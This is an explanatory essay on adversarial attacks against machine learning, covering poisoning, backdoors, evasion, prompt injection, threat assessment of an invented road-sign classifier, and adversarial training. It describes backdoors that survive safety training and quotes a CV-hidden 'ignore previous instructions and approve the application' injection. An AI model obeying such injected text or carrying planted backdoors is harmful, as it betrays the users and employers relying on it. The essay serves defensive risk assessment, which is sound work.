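# Adversarial attacks on machine learning: from threat assessment to training, testing and standards

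## What adversarial attacks are and where they strike

In an adversarial attack on a machine-learning system, an attacker tries to make the system give wrong outputs, break down, leak information or do something its owner has forbidden. The attack exploits the way the system learned its behaviour from data. The best-known cases come from computer vision. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them, and have printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for another person. Attacks outside the laboratory tend to be cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, in which people used masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits.

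*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 100-2 E2025, collects these cases in a taxonomy of attacks. It treats predictive AI, which assigns a label or number to an input, as a spam filter does, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, as a chatbot does.

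Adversarial attacks predate the current boom in machine learning. In 2004 researchers showed that altered messages could get past linear spam filters, and in 2006 others corrupted the training of a system that generated signatures for computer worms, the first known attack of its type. In 2013 two groups independently used calculus instead of guesswork to find damaging inputs, and one of them showed that deep neural networks were easy to attack this way.

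### From training data to deployment

To build a classifier that recognises road signs, for example, developers collect photographs and label each one with the right answer. These labelled photographs are the training data. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers called weights, to lower a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The weights encode whatever rule the model learns for recognising a stop sign, and nobody writes that rule by hand.

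The developers must still choose settings that the algorithm does not, such as the size of the model or when to stop training. They compare candidate models on validation data, which are photographs not used to fit the weights. A model that does well on its training photographs but badly on these has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental patterns in the training set that do not carry over to new photographs. Once the choices are final, the developers run the model on test data, which they have not used for any decision, and then deploy it to classify unlabeled signs.

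The EU's AI Act contains the same three terms, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard (prEN 18282) from two European standards bodies, adopts them. Developers use training data to fit a system's learnable parameters. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune its non-learnable parameters and its learning process. Testing data provide an independent evaluation to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market. If a team changes the model after seeing the test score and then tests it again on the same data, the evaluation is no longer independent, and the test data have become validation data.

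"Validation" has two meanings. Machine-learning engineers usually use it for the tuning step just described, while people who build medical devices or railway signals use it for checking that a finished system is fit for its intended use. If a safety officer asks "Did you validate the model?", an engineer who has only chosen when to stop training can honestly say yes. In the AI Act's vocabulary, the independent evaluation on testing data is closer to what the safety officer means. The whole validation process includes every check on a trained model before release, from tuning to final evaluation.

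Generative models go through more stages, and more organisations are involved. A developer first pre-trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of internet text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of example answers. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Another company may then fine-tune the model again, add a system prompt (standing instructions for one application), connect it to a document store or let it operate software tools.

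Attackers can also strike after a model's release. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists maintenance as the last of four phases, after design, development and deployment. Models degrade as the world changes, so their owners retrain them on fresh data. Each retraining gives attackers another chance to tamper with the training data.

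### The attacks, stage by stage

Data poisoning is an attack that inserts or alters training data to change what the model learns. In BadNets, a 2017 experiment, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor is planted behaviour like this, which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Outside research, attackers have targeted systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Large models have an additional weakness because publishers often distribute a training set as a list of web addresses. An attacker who buys some of the domains on the list can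 replace the data that the next developer downloads.

In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model or a pre-trained component, rather than the data, before others build on it. The attacker might publish a language model with a backdoor and wait for companies to adapt it. Researchers have built backdoors that survive the adopter's fine-tuning.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The road sign with stickers is one. Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that they still sounded very much like the originals, but a speech-to-text model transcribed them as any sentence the attacker chose.

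Prompt injection works on applications that combine the developer's instructions and outside text in a single prompt to a language model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the application. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate doesn't use the system but writes text that it later processes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user.

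Attacks on confidentiality seek information held in a model or the system around it. In membership inference, an attacker finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which can expose that person's diagnosis if the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build a functional copy, often to prepare for an evasion attack.

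The terms for adversarial attacks are not quite settled. NIST's taxonomy uses "privacy" where most security engineers would write "confidentiality". Classifications also differ, which is more awkward. If an attacker plants a false document in the store from which a chatbot retrieves its facts, CEN-CENELEC counts this as data poisoning, while Vassilev and colleagues count it as indirect prompt injection because the attack happens when the model is in use. A company that reports incidents under both schemes would have to file the same event under two headings. NIST has also flagged an error on the page where the index of attack identifiers in Vassilev and colleagues begins, so a code is worth checking before it is copied into a contract.

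### Goals, access and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. Early attackers did this to spam filters by poisoning the training data with emails full of ordinary words, which made the filters block so much genuine mail that they were hardly worth using. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information. Generative systems are also open to misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the model, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

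The same technique can serve different goals. An instruction hidden on a web page could make a chatbot loop pointlessly, summarise the page falsely or forward the user's private emails. It therefore helps to consider separately what the attacker must be able to control. The table merges the lists that Vassilev and colleagues give for predictive and generative systems.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | Typical attacks |
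|---|---|---|
| Training data | Insert or change examples, with or without control of their labels | Data poisoning, backdoors |
| The model | Change parameters, or send false updates where many parties train one model jointly | Model poisoning; fine-tuning that strips out refusals |
| Source code | Alter the learning algorithm or a library it depends on | Backdoors, above all where a company outsources its training |
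| Inputs at the time of use | Alter what the finished model receives | Evasion, triggering a backdoor |
| Queries | Send inputs and see the answers | Black-box evasion, direct prompt injection, model extraction |
| Outside resources | Edit documents or web pages that the system will fetch | Indirect prompt injection |

Backdoor poisoning is unusual because the attacker has to both plant a pattern during training and present it later as the trigger.

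Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data, architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge and typically can only send queries. Grey-box attacks fall anywhere between the two. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers use them to learn how a system performs in the worst case. White-box attacks also include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

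Keeping a model's details secret offers limited protection. Recent black-box methods usually find a successful evasion in fewer than 1,000 queries. Adversarial examples also transfer between models, so an attacker can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to develop an attack, and then use the result on the real target. Researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection in roughly this way.

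Real attackers may not go to such trouble. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the taxonomy cites, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an attack. Optimised attacks show how badly a model can fail, but they are a poor guide to what criminals will bother to do. Testers therefore have to write down a threat model, which states the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge and capabilities, and they need a threat assessment to find out which threat models matter for the system.

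### Why small changes are enough

It is not obvious that a change too faint to notice should alter a model's answer. The arithmetic is easiest in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the attacker may change each input value by at most ε. This limit is the perturbation budget. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Every change now pushes in the same direction, so nothing cancels:

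largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. If all 10,000 weights have size 0.01, their absolute values add up to 100. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.01, about two and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, can then shift the score by 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. This moves a picture with a score of −0.6 to +0.4 and changes its class, though each pixel contributes only 0.0001 to the shift.

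Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel independently goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. So a model that handles grainy photographs well may still have no defence against noise chosen by an attacker.

The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which gives the total shift in a linear model's score as εmn, where ε is the limit on the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The total shift grows with n even though ε stays fixed. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the highly non-linear nature of neural networks, but this one needs only a linear model. A deep network has no single list of weights that connects input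 to score, but an attacker can compute its gradient, which is how much the loss would change with each input value. The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper, changes every input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

The linear account is not a full explanation. A shift of 1.0 matters only if ordinary scores lie within 1.0 of the boundary. If they run to plus or minus 50, the shift doesn't help the attacker. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) supports the linear account with controlled experiments, but also notes other experiments in which linear classifiers did not always suffer from adversarial examples.

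Later accounts look at what a network learns. According to an influential view from 2019, models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label on clean data but do not survive small perturbations. As evidence, a classifier trained only on adversarial examples can still learn to tell categories apart. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point to superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has neurons. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, so an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many unrelated ones, which would explain why the perturbations look like noise. They claim only that superposition is at least one cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two ideas using a synthetic dataset in which the experimenters fixed beforehand which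 features were robust. Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer to pack. This result is limited to synthetic data, and the paper still calls the origins of adversarial examples an open area of research.

### How this differs from a software flaw

AI systems are also software and have ordinary bugs. DSIT calls a weakness an AI vulnerability if it exists only because of the machine learning, and a software vulnerability if it would be there anyway. A stolen server password counts as a software vulnerability even if the server holds a language model.

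A typical software flaw has a specific location where it can be repaired. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web page field meant for, say, a name, and the database executes it. The programmer can fix the cause with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets the typed text as a command. Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection a similar flaw, but David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. They agree that prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model through one channel. He objects that a language model has no inner distinction between the two to enforce, because it only predicts the next token, so the problem may never have a complete fix as SQL injection does. His argument is based on how present models work and is not a proof, but when planning a repair it seems safer to assume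 he is right. He advises limiting what the surrounding system can do when the model goes wrong.

The other attacks present the same difficulty. The linear example had no faulty line of code. The multiplication and addition were correct, and the weights were the ones that training produced. Inspection does not help much either. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for planted vulnerabilities in the way they can often audit open-source code.

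A repair therefore has to change what the model has learned. The known options for a backdoor are to prune parts of the network, fine-tune it or retrain it. The cheaper options can fail, since some backdoors survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Retraining a large model on clean data is slow and expensive, and it requires knowing which data are clean. It also produces new weights, so the team has to repeat the tests that the old model passed.

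## How a threat assessment of an AI system is made

A threat assessment examines a particular system and produces two lists, one of the attacks its builders will guard against and one of the attacks they will accept. Most of the work is ordinary security risk analysis, for which there is already an international standard, ISO/IEC 27005. Machine learning adds assets that older checklists omit, and a step in which someone converts each threat into numbers that the people who train and test the model can use.

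The example here is an invented company that builds a road-sign recogniser for cars. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to a classifier, and the result goes to the driver's display and the speed control. The company's training set has 100,000 labelled photographs, 40,000 of them from public websites. To save time, the company started with a pre-trained image model from a public repository. Before release, it compresses the finished model to fit a small chip in the car.

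### Assets and setting

The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* calls for, at a minimum, an inventory of an organisation's current and planned uses of AI, followed by a risk analysis of them. The Exchange is an open handbook that more than 170 practitioners write within OWASP, a software security non-profit. For each use, the assessors list the assets. The sign company's assets are its photographs and labels, its validation and test sets, the pre-trained model, the finished weights and the training code. A chatbot's owner would add the system prompt, the documents the chatbot retrieves, its stored memory and the credentials for any tools it uses. Assessors can easily forget the evaluation sets, but an attacker who can alter the test photographs can make a bad model pass its tests.

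*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own design reviews, tells reviewers to assume that the training data and the organisation supplying them are already compromised. In one of its examples, a company scrapes data on oil futures from a trusted website, and an attacker who breaks into the website can then poison the company's model at will. Under this assumption, the sign company's assessment should include the websites that the 40,000 public photographs came from, although the company controls none of them.

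Next the assessors describe the setting: who runs each part of the system, who can reach its inputs and what happens as a result of its outputs. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* separates firms that use a hosted model, firms that run another party's model themselves and firms that train or adapt one. A firm that uses a hosted model is still responsible for its own prompts, retrieved data and tool permissions. Products often combine these arrangements, so the Exchange recommends recording who is responsible for each component. The sign company is responsible for its photographs and its training, but it has to get evidence about the pre-trained model from the publisher or do without it.

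In Europe, the law partly determines how widely to draw the boundary of the system. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report on the proposed law by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system and not the model alone, because the Act regulates systems and a model is only an essential component of one. The risk assessment therefore has to consider the whole design. Methods for securing models have known limits, but under this reading a company may still comply if it reduces the risk effectively with measures elsewhere in the system.

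The sign company could, for instance, have the car compare each reading with a digital map and not speed up when the two disagree. Stickers that turned a 30 into an 80 would still fool the classifier, but the car would not accelerate. The map doesn't include temporary signs at roadworks, so there the car depends on the classifier. The Joint Research Centre concedes that measures outside the model may not always be enough, and that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. Without this concession, a company could easily use "secure the system" as an excuse for leaving a weak model as it is.

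Recital 76 of the adopted Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, still covers attacks on training data and trained models as well as on the digital assets and infrastructure around them. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that even if a model is found to be secure, the application built around it may not be.

### Finding threats and vulnerabilities

MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. It arranges attacks in a matrix of tactics, which are an attacker's aims at a given stage of an attack, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from a security-training company, identifies two tactics that a threat model for ordinary networks lacks. "AI Model Access" covers the levels of access an attacker might have, from querying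 a public service to holding the weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model offline. An assessor of the sign recogniser can use both to work out what an attacker would gain just by buying the car.

ATLAS grows quickly, so an assessment has to name the release it used. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 edition had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. CyberDefenders counts roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 entries with sub-techniques. The MITRE centre CTID (2026) attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to its project on agents and large language models. The September 2025 edition also introduced a maturity level for each technique, which helps an assessor distinguish laboratory results from reported attacks. The level "feasible" means that the technique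 has worked in a research or academic setting.

A catalogue of 170 threats is too long to defend against in full, so the OWASP AI Exchange offers a decision tree to shorten it. The answers to its questions about the system determine which threats apply. The recogniser classifies things, so evasion applies. Data poisoning applies because the company trains on outside data, and supply-chain model poisoning applies because it builds on another party's model. The model runs in the customer's car, where somebody could tamper with it or copy it. Attacks that recover training data matter if the street photographs show faces or number plates, but the company can probably rule these attacks out if it blurs both before training. The model can also trigger an action, which raises the impact of every threat to its behaviour.

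The Exchange gives an example of a threat that the tree removes. An agent built on a language model is in theory open to indirect prompt injection. But if its owner is worried only about a leak of company data, and the agent has no means of sending data to an attacker, the threat remains theoretical and needs no treatment. The threat would return if the agent gained such a means, for example through a connection to email.

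Microsoft guidance by Marshall and colleagues provides questions for security engineers and data scientists to discuss in a meeting. The two groups seldom have each other's training, and the guidance lets them discuss threats without it. One question is, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Others cover whether the team can go back to an earlier version of the model and what trolling would look like for the product. The guidance dates from 2019 and has little on chatbots beyond trolls who manipulate them, but the questions are still useful.

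A threat becomes a risk only where the system has a weakness that the attack can exploit, and many weaknesses lie outside the mathematics. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing and Deploying AI Systems* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from Sandia, an American national laboratory, describes such cases. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository. The files exploited Pickle, a storage format that can run code when somebody opens a file, and people were still finding models that used the same trick a year later. The paper also cites research in which compressing a model triggers a planted behaviour that the full-size model does not show. If the sign company tests its model only before compressing it, it will miss that behaviour.

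### Rating likelihood and impact

The OWASP AI Exchange takes its likelihood factors from several risk standards. The factors include the attacker's access, skills, budget and motive, the number of people who could attempt the attack, the chance of getting caught and the record of past incidents. Motive matters a lot. A spammer gains from getting a message past a filter, but a patient who sends a photograph of a skin complaint for diagnosis usually gains nothing from a wrong answer, so the same kind of attack is a minor risk in diagnosis. The Exchange gives an exception, a patient who fakes a disease to claim compensation from a restaurant.

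Putting stickers on road signs takes no computer access and little money, so many people could do it, and few would be caught. The usual motive is mischief, but the result could be a fatal crash. Poisoning the public photographs is harder, because the attacker has to find out where the company gets them and then wait for the next training run. But successful poisoning would affect every car with the new model, not just the cars that pass one sign. The sign company might therefore rate poisoning as less likely but more damaging than stickers. Organisations usually plot such ratings on a heat map, a grid of likelihood against impact, and start with the threats that rate high on both.

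Marshall and colleagues assign a severity to each type of attack. Forcing a model to give a label of the attacker's choice is "critical", while making it give any wrong label is "important", one step lower. A company with hundreds of products can use these ratings as starting values, but they are too coarse for a traffic-sign recogniser, because misreading a stop sign as anything else is dangerous.

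### FRAME: a score for each attack

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) tried to replace this judgment with a calculation that a system's owner can run without expertise in adversarial attacks. The owner describes the system and picks one attacker, such as an employee or a customer. ChatGPT then adapts a standard questionnaire to that description. The owner answers questions about the type of task, data and model, how easily the attacker could do various things, and how bad each kind of damage would be. *FRAME* converts the answers about the attacker and the damage into numbers between 0 and 1.

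FRAME also has two components that stay the same for every system. The first is a mapping, made with expert help, that gives the conditions and the damage for each attack on a fixed list. The second is a dataset of attacks from academic papers, which supplies success rates. If no paper matches the system exactly, the program loosens the matching criteria in steps and gives less weight to more distant results.

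To score an attack, FRAME multiplies the numbers for all the conditions it needs, so an attack with many hard conditions gets a low feasibility. It does this separately for the digital and the physical version. It then takes logarithms and rescales the results, so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. The remaining steps are:

likelihood in one mode = rescaled feasibility × success rate

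overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

risk score = 10 × overall likelihood × impact

The numbers in this example of the sticker attack are invented. Changing the camera's digital signal is difficult for a passer-by, so its feasibility is 0.2, but it would work 90% of the time, which gives a likelihood of 0.18. Putting up a sticker has a feasibility of 0.8 and works 50% of the time, which gives a likelihood of 0.40. The overall likelihood is 1 − 0.82 × 0.60 = 0.508. With an impact of 0.9, the risk score is about 4.6 out of 10.

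The published formula for impact is flawed because it multiplies (1 − severity) over all the kinds of damage, so the result falls as the damage gets worse, although Shapira and colleagues describe an impact that rises. They presumably meant 1 minus that product. The rescaling also makes the scores more meaningful for ranking within a system than for comparing systems. The most feasible attack gets a 1 even on a very well-protected system, so a 6 can mean different levels of danger for different products.

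Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems from different organisations, including an email malware filter, a mobile-network traffic controller and a satellite communication system. On an e-commerce site, the model scored customers' product reviews, and the assessment considered an attacker posing as a buyer. FRAME gave its highest scores, 5.98 and 5.59, to two kinds of evasion in which the attacker writes reviews that the model overrates. Attacks that slow the system down scored about 2.8, and copying the model scored 2.7. The site's developers agreed with the ranking. Across the six systems, three experts in adversarial machine learning rated FRAME's accuracy 9 out of 10 on average.

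The 9 out of 10 is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, so the evaluation doesn't show whether they would have reached the same order on their own. They also gave their answers jointly, in one questionnaire filled in after discussion. The evaluation did not include carrying out the attacks to see which ones worked. A language model extracted the underlying data from papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Published papers also tend to report attacks that succeeded, which probably inflates the success rates.

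FRAME can still be useful to a team with no specialist, since it makes them answer the right questions and gives them a first ranking to debate. Its likelihood is best read as the chance that an attack would work if somebody tried it, because the conditions in the formula describe only what the attacker can do. The people reading the ranking have to judge whether anyone would try.

### Choosing measures and recording what remains

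The OWASP AI Exchange offers four options for each risk. The sign company can mitigate the risk by training the classifier differently or adding the map check. It can avoid the risk by disconnecting the recogniser from the speed control, so that the recogniser only informs the driver. It can transfer the risk through insurance or a contract, though a payout doesn't protect the people on the road. Or it can accept the risk. The Exchange recommends weighing what each measure costs against how well it works, and starting with cheap measures against the highest risks. If a supplier is responsible for a threat, the company still has to verify that the supplier deals with it.

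The assessment is complete when the company has reduced, transferred or avoided each risk enough for somebody to accept what is left. The company records this residual risk in a risk register with an owner and a status. A useful entry describes the remaining weakness and what was tested, rather than just saying "Stickers: mitigated". For example, it could read, "Stickers covering more than 5% of a sign can still change the reading. The map check does not help at roadworks. We tested model version 4.2 after compression." The version matters because a new model, threshold or data source can invalidate earlier evidence. Incidents after release are another reason to reopen the entry.

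Shapira and colleagues also propose calculating the risk that remains after a defence by multiplying the original score by the attack's success rate against models with that defence. For the review site, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate to 30%, which reduced the top score from 5.984 to 1.795. But the original score already included a success rate, so the formula counts it twice. If a defence lowers an attack's success rate from 50% to 30%, the risk falls to about 60% of its original value, but the formula cuts it to 30%. A company that used this formula for its register would understate its residual risk.

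### From a threat to a threat model

"Vandals may put stickers on signs" is a perfectly good entry in a risk register, but an engineer can't train or test a model with it. How large are the stickers, and who chose the pattern? Until somebody decides, each engineer will pick whatever is convenient, and the test result will say little about the threat that worried the assessors. The threat model settles these questions in advance. For an evasion attack it defines A(x), the set of all altered versions of an input x that the attacker may produce. The model is robust on x if

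f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

where f(x′) is the model's answer and y is the right one.

For the stickers, the sign company might assume the attacker can change at most 5% of the sign's area, in any colour and at any position, seen from 5 to 50 metres away in daylight or at night. In a picture of a sign with 64 by 64 pixels, the attacker can then set up to 204 of the 4,096 pixels to any value. A perturbation budget of ε = 0.01 for each pixel describes a different attacker, who can change all 4,096 pixels but none of them visibly. A white sticker on a black digit changes a pixel from 0 to 1, which is a hundred times that budget. A company that trained and tested only with ε = 0.01 could therefore report excellent robustness while knowing almost nothing about how its system responds to stickers.

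For poisoning, the threat model includes the number of training examples the attacker controls. Suppose the largest website that a stranger could take over supplies one in every 200 of the company's public photographs. The attacker could then control 200 photographs, or 0.2% of the training set. The company must also determine whether the attacker controls the labels, as would happen if it copied them from captions on the website. The attacker is in a weaker position if the company's own staff label every photograph, because the attacker can then only change how the pictures look.

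The number of queries an attacker can make depends more on the setting than on the model. A firm with an online service can limit how often each customer calls it. The sign company can't, because an attacker who owns the car can hold a screen in front of the camera and read the answers off the dashboard. At five seconds a picture, 1,000 queries take less than an hour and a half, and many black-box attacks need fewer. The attacker can also download the pre-trained model that the company started from and may be able to read the finished weights off the chip, so the cautious choice is to test against an attacker who knows the model fully.

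The 5% figure is a judgment, and the company should record its reasons for choosing it. No training will help if the allowed stickers cover half the sign, since a human driver can't read it either, and the company will learn nothing from testing with stickers that cover only 0.1%, because the model will pass. The table uses the invented figures above to show what three threats to the recogniser mean for the engineers.

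| Threat | Threat model | Requirement for the training algorithm | Requirement for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on signs | Any pattern on up to 5% of the sign; full knowledge of the model | Learn from signs with misleading stickers of that size, in changing positions; faint noise is not enough | Compute new stickers against the finished model and measure robust accuracy, then repeat with printed stickers on real signs |
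| Poisoned public images | Up to 200 of 100,000 photographs; labels too, if they come from captions | Limit the influence of any small group of examples; keep the origin of each photograph so that the team can remove a bad source and retrain | Use test photographs from a separate, trusted source, and search for triggers as well as measuring clean accuracy |
| Tampered pre-trained model | Attacker chose all the starting weights but does not see the company's own photographs | Do not count on fine-tuning to erase a backdoor; be able to start again from another model | Open the file in isolation, test the compressed version that goes into the car, and compare it with a model from another source |

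The table includes a search for triggers because ordinary test images contain none. In an example from an older draft of the OWASP AI Exchange, an attacker has made a recogniser classify stop signs with yellow stickers as 35-mile-an-hour signs. The recogniser passes its tests because the test images show no such stickers, so the error appears only on the road.

### How realistic should the attacker be?

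Apruzzese and co-authors, who conducted the study of phishing pages, argue that real attackers seldom compute gradients and prefer simpler methods. Computing a gradient requires a copy of the model, or a good substitute, and some mathematical skill. A criminal who can reach the same goal by trying a few variations, or by breaking into a server, has no reason to compute one. Smith and Ingram draw on this work and conclude that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. An intruder can change the model's parameters directly. Smith and Ingram also think that much academic work ignores operating conditions and may fail in real situations.

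If this is right, a company that spends its whole budget on resistance to faint noise has prepared for the attacks researchers study rather than the ones real attackers are likely to use. Research does tend to assume well-informed attackers. In FRAME's dataset, 52% of all attacks and about 55% of those in computer vision assume full knowledge of the model. Physical attacks also succeed less often than digital ones in every field the dataset covers, so a success rate measured on image files is likely to overstate the danger on the road.

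Attacks transfer between models, so the attacker does not need the target's gradient. According to the older OWASP draft, even attacks developed against simple substitute models tend to transfer very well. The draft gives no measurements, so this claim is better treated as practitioners' experience than as a rate to plan with. Marshall and colleagues also note that the attacker does all the probing offline, so the target's owner may see no suspicious traffic. This weakens the evidence that such attacks are rare, since a company can only count the attacks it notices.

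As Smith and Ingram state, their comparison also depends on the attacker already having access to the computer system. A person with a roll of tape at the roadside does not have that access, but can easily try out shapes by hand or print a pattern that somebody else has computed. The need for skill therefore protects the sign recogniser less than it would if every attacker had to work out an attack from scratch.

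The two positions bear on different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. When the sign company rates likelihood, it should give real weight to the evidence from Apruzzese and co-authors, which favours spending on access control and on checks of downloaded files. When it tests the classifier, it still has good reason to compute gradients, because doing so is usually a much faster way to find a sticker that fools the classifier than trial and error. The company has to base the set of allowed changes on what real attackers do. That set should include tape, paint, dirt and partial covering, whether or not anybody computed them, and a stronger optimiser can't make up for leaving them out.

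## Training a model to withstand altered inputs

Once the sign company has written down A(x), the set of altered images that the attacker may produce from a photograph x, its engineers can build that set into the training algorithm. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here L is the loss on photograph xᵢ with the correct label yᵢ. Each photograph enters the sum as the camera took it. Unless some of the photographs happen to show a stop sign with a sticker on it, nothing in the sum trains the model to classify such a sign correctly.

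Adversarial training replaces each photograph's loss with the highest loss that the attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ max L(θ, x′, yᵢ), with the maximum over all x′ in A(xᵢ)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this min-max objective in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to describe attacks and defences in one formula. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging version of a photograph. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even on that version. The threat model enters the formula only through the set A(x).

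Most research uses one of two simple sets of allowed changes. In the ℓ∞ set, each pixel value can change by at most ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. The ℓ2 set limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

If the worst loss over all allowed versions of a photograph is low, no allowed attack on it will work. But nobody can check every version, so the developer has to search for one with a high loss. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8 steps up or down gives most of them 17 possible settings, which makes around 17³⁰⁷² versions.

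### Projected gradient descent

Where the fast gradient sign method makes a single change of the full budget, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇ₓL for each pixel, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.

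If a pixel has brightness 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, the search can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. If the search starts the pixel at 103 with a step size of 2, and the loss rises with brightness at every step, the first two steps take it to 105 and then 107. The third would take it to 109, so the projection puts it back to 108. The other pixels move at the same time, and because the network isn't linear, the best direction for one pixel can change as the others move.

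The training loop works like this:

1. Take a batch of photographs and their labels.
2. Move every pixel to a random value within ε of the original.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient for each pixel, take one step, and project. Repeat this K times.
4. Compute the loss on the altered photographs with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The loop then continues with the next batch, and the attack starts again against the updated weights. A fixed set of adversarial examples would be less useful, because the model could learn those examples and still be fooled by new ones.

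Step 4 treats the altered photographs as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but in their experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether projected gradient descent (PGD) was missing altered images with much higher loss. For several pictures, it ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The paper concluded that other attacks based only on gradients would probably not do much better. This is good evidence that worse images are hard to find with gradients,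 but it does not rule them out. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, so a model can look safe in training and still have an adversarial example that the search missed.

For their main test they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. Their network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Because robust accuracy for the same model depends on the attack, a figure means little unless the attack is named.

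Anyone planning to train this way can also learn from two of their failures. When they trained with the one-step attack at a large budget, the network overfitted to the narrow range of images the attack produced and showed no robustness to PGD. When they trained very small networks against PGD, some gave the same class for every image. Keeping the decision boundary out of a whole region around each picture takes a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network, which may not fit on the sign company's small chip.

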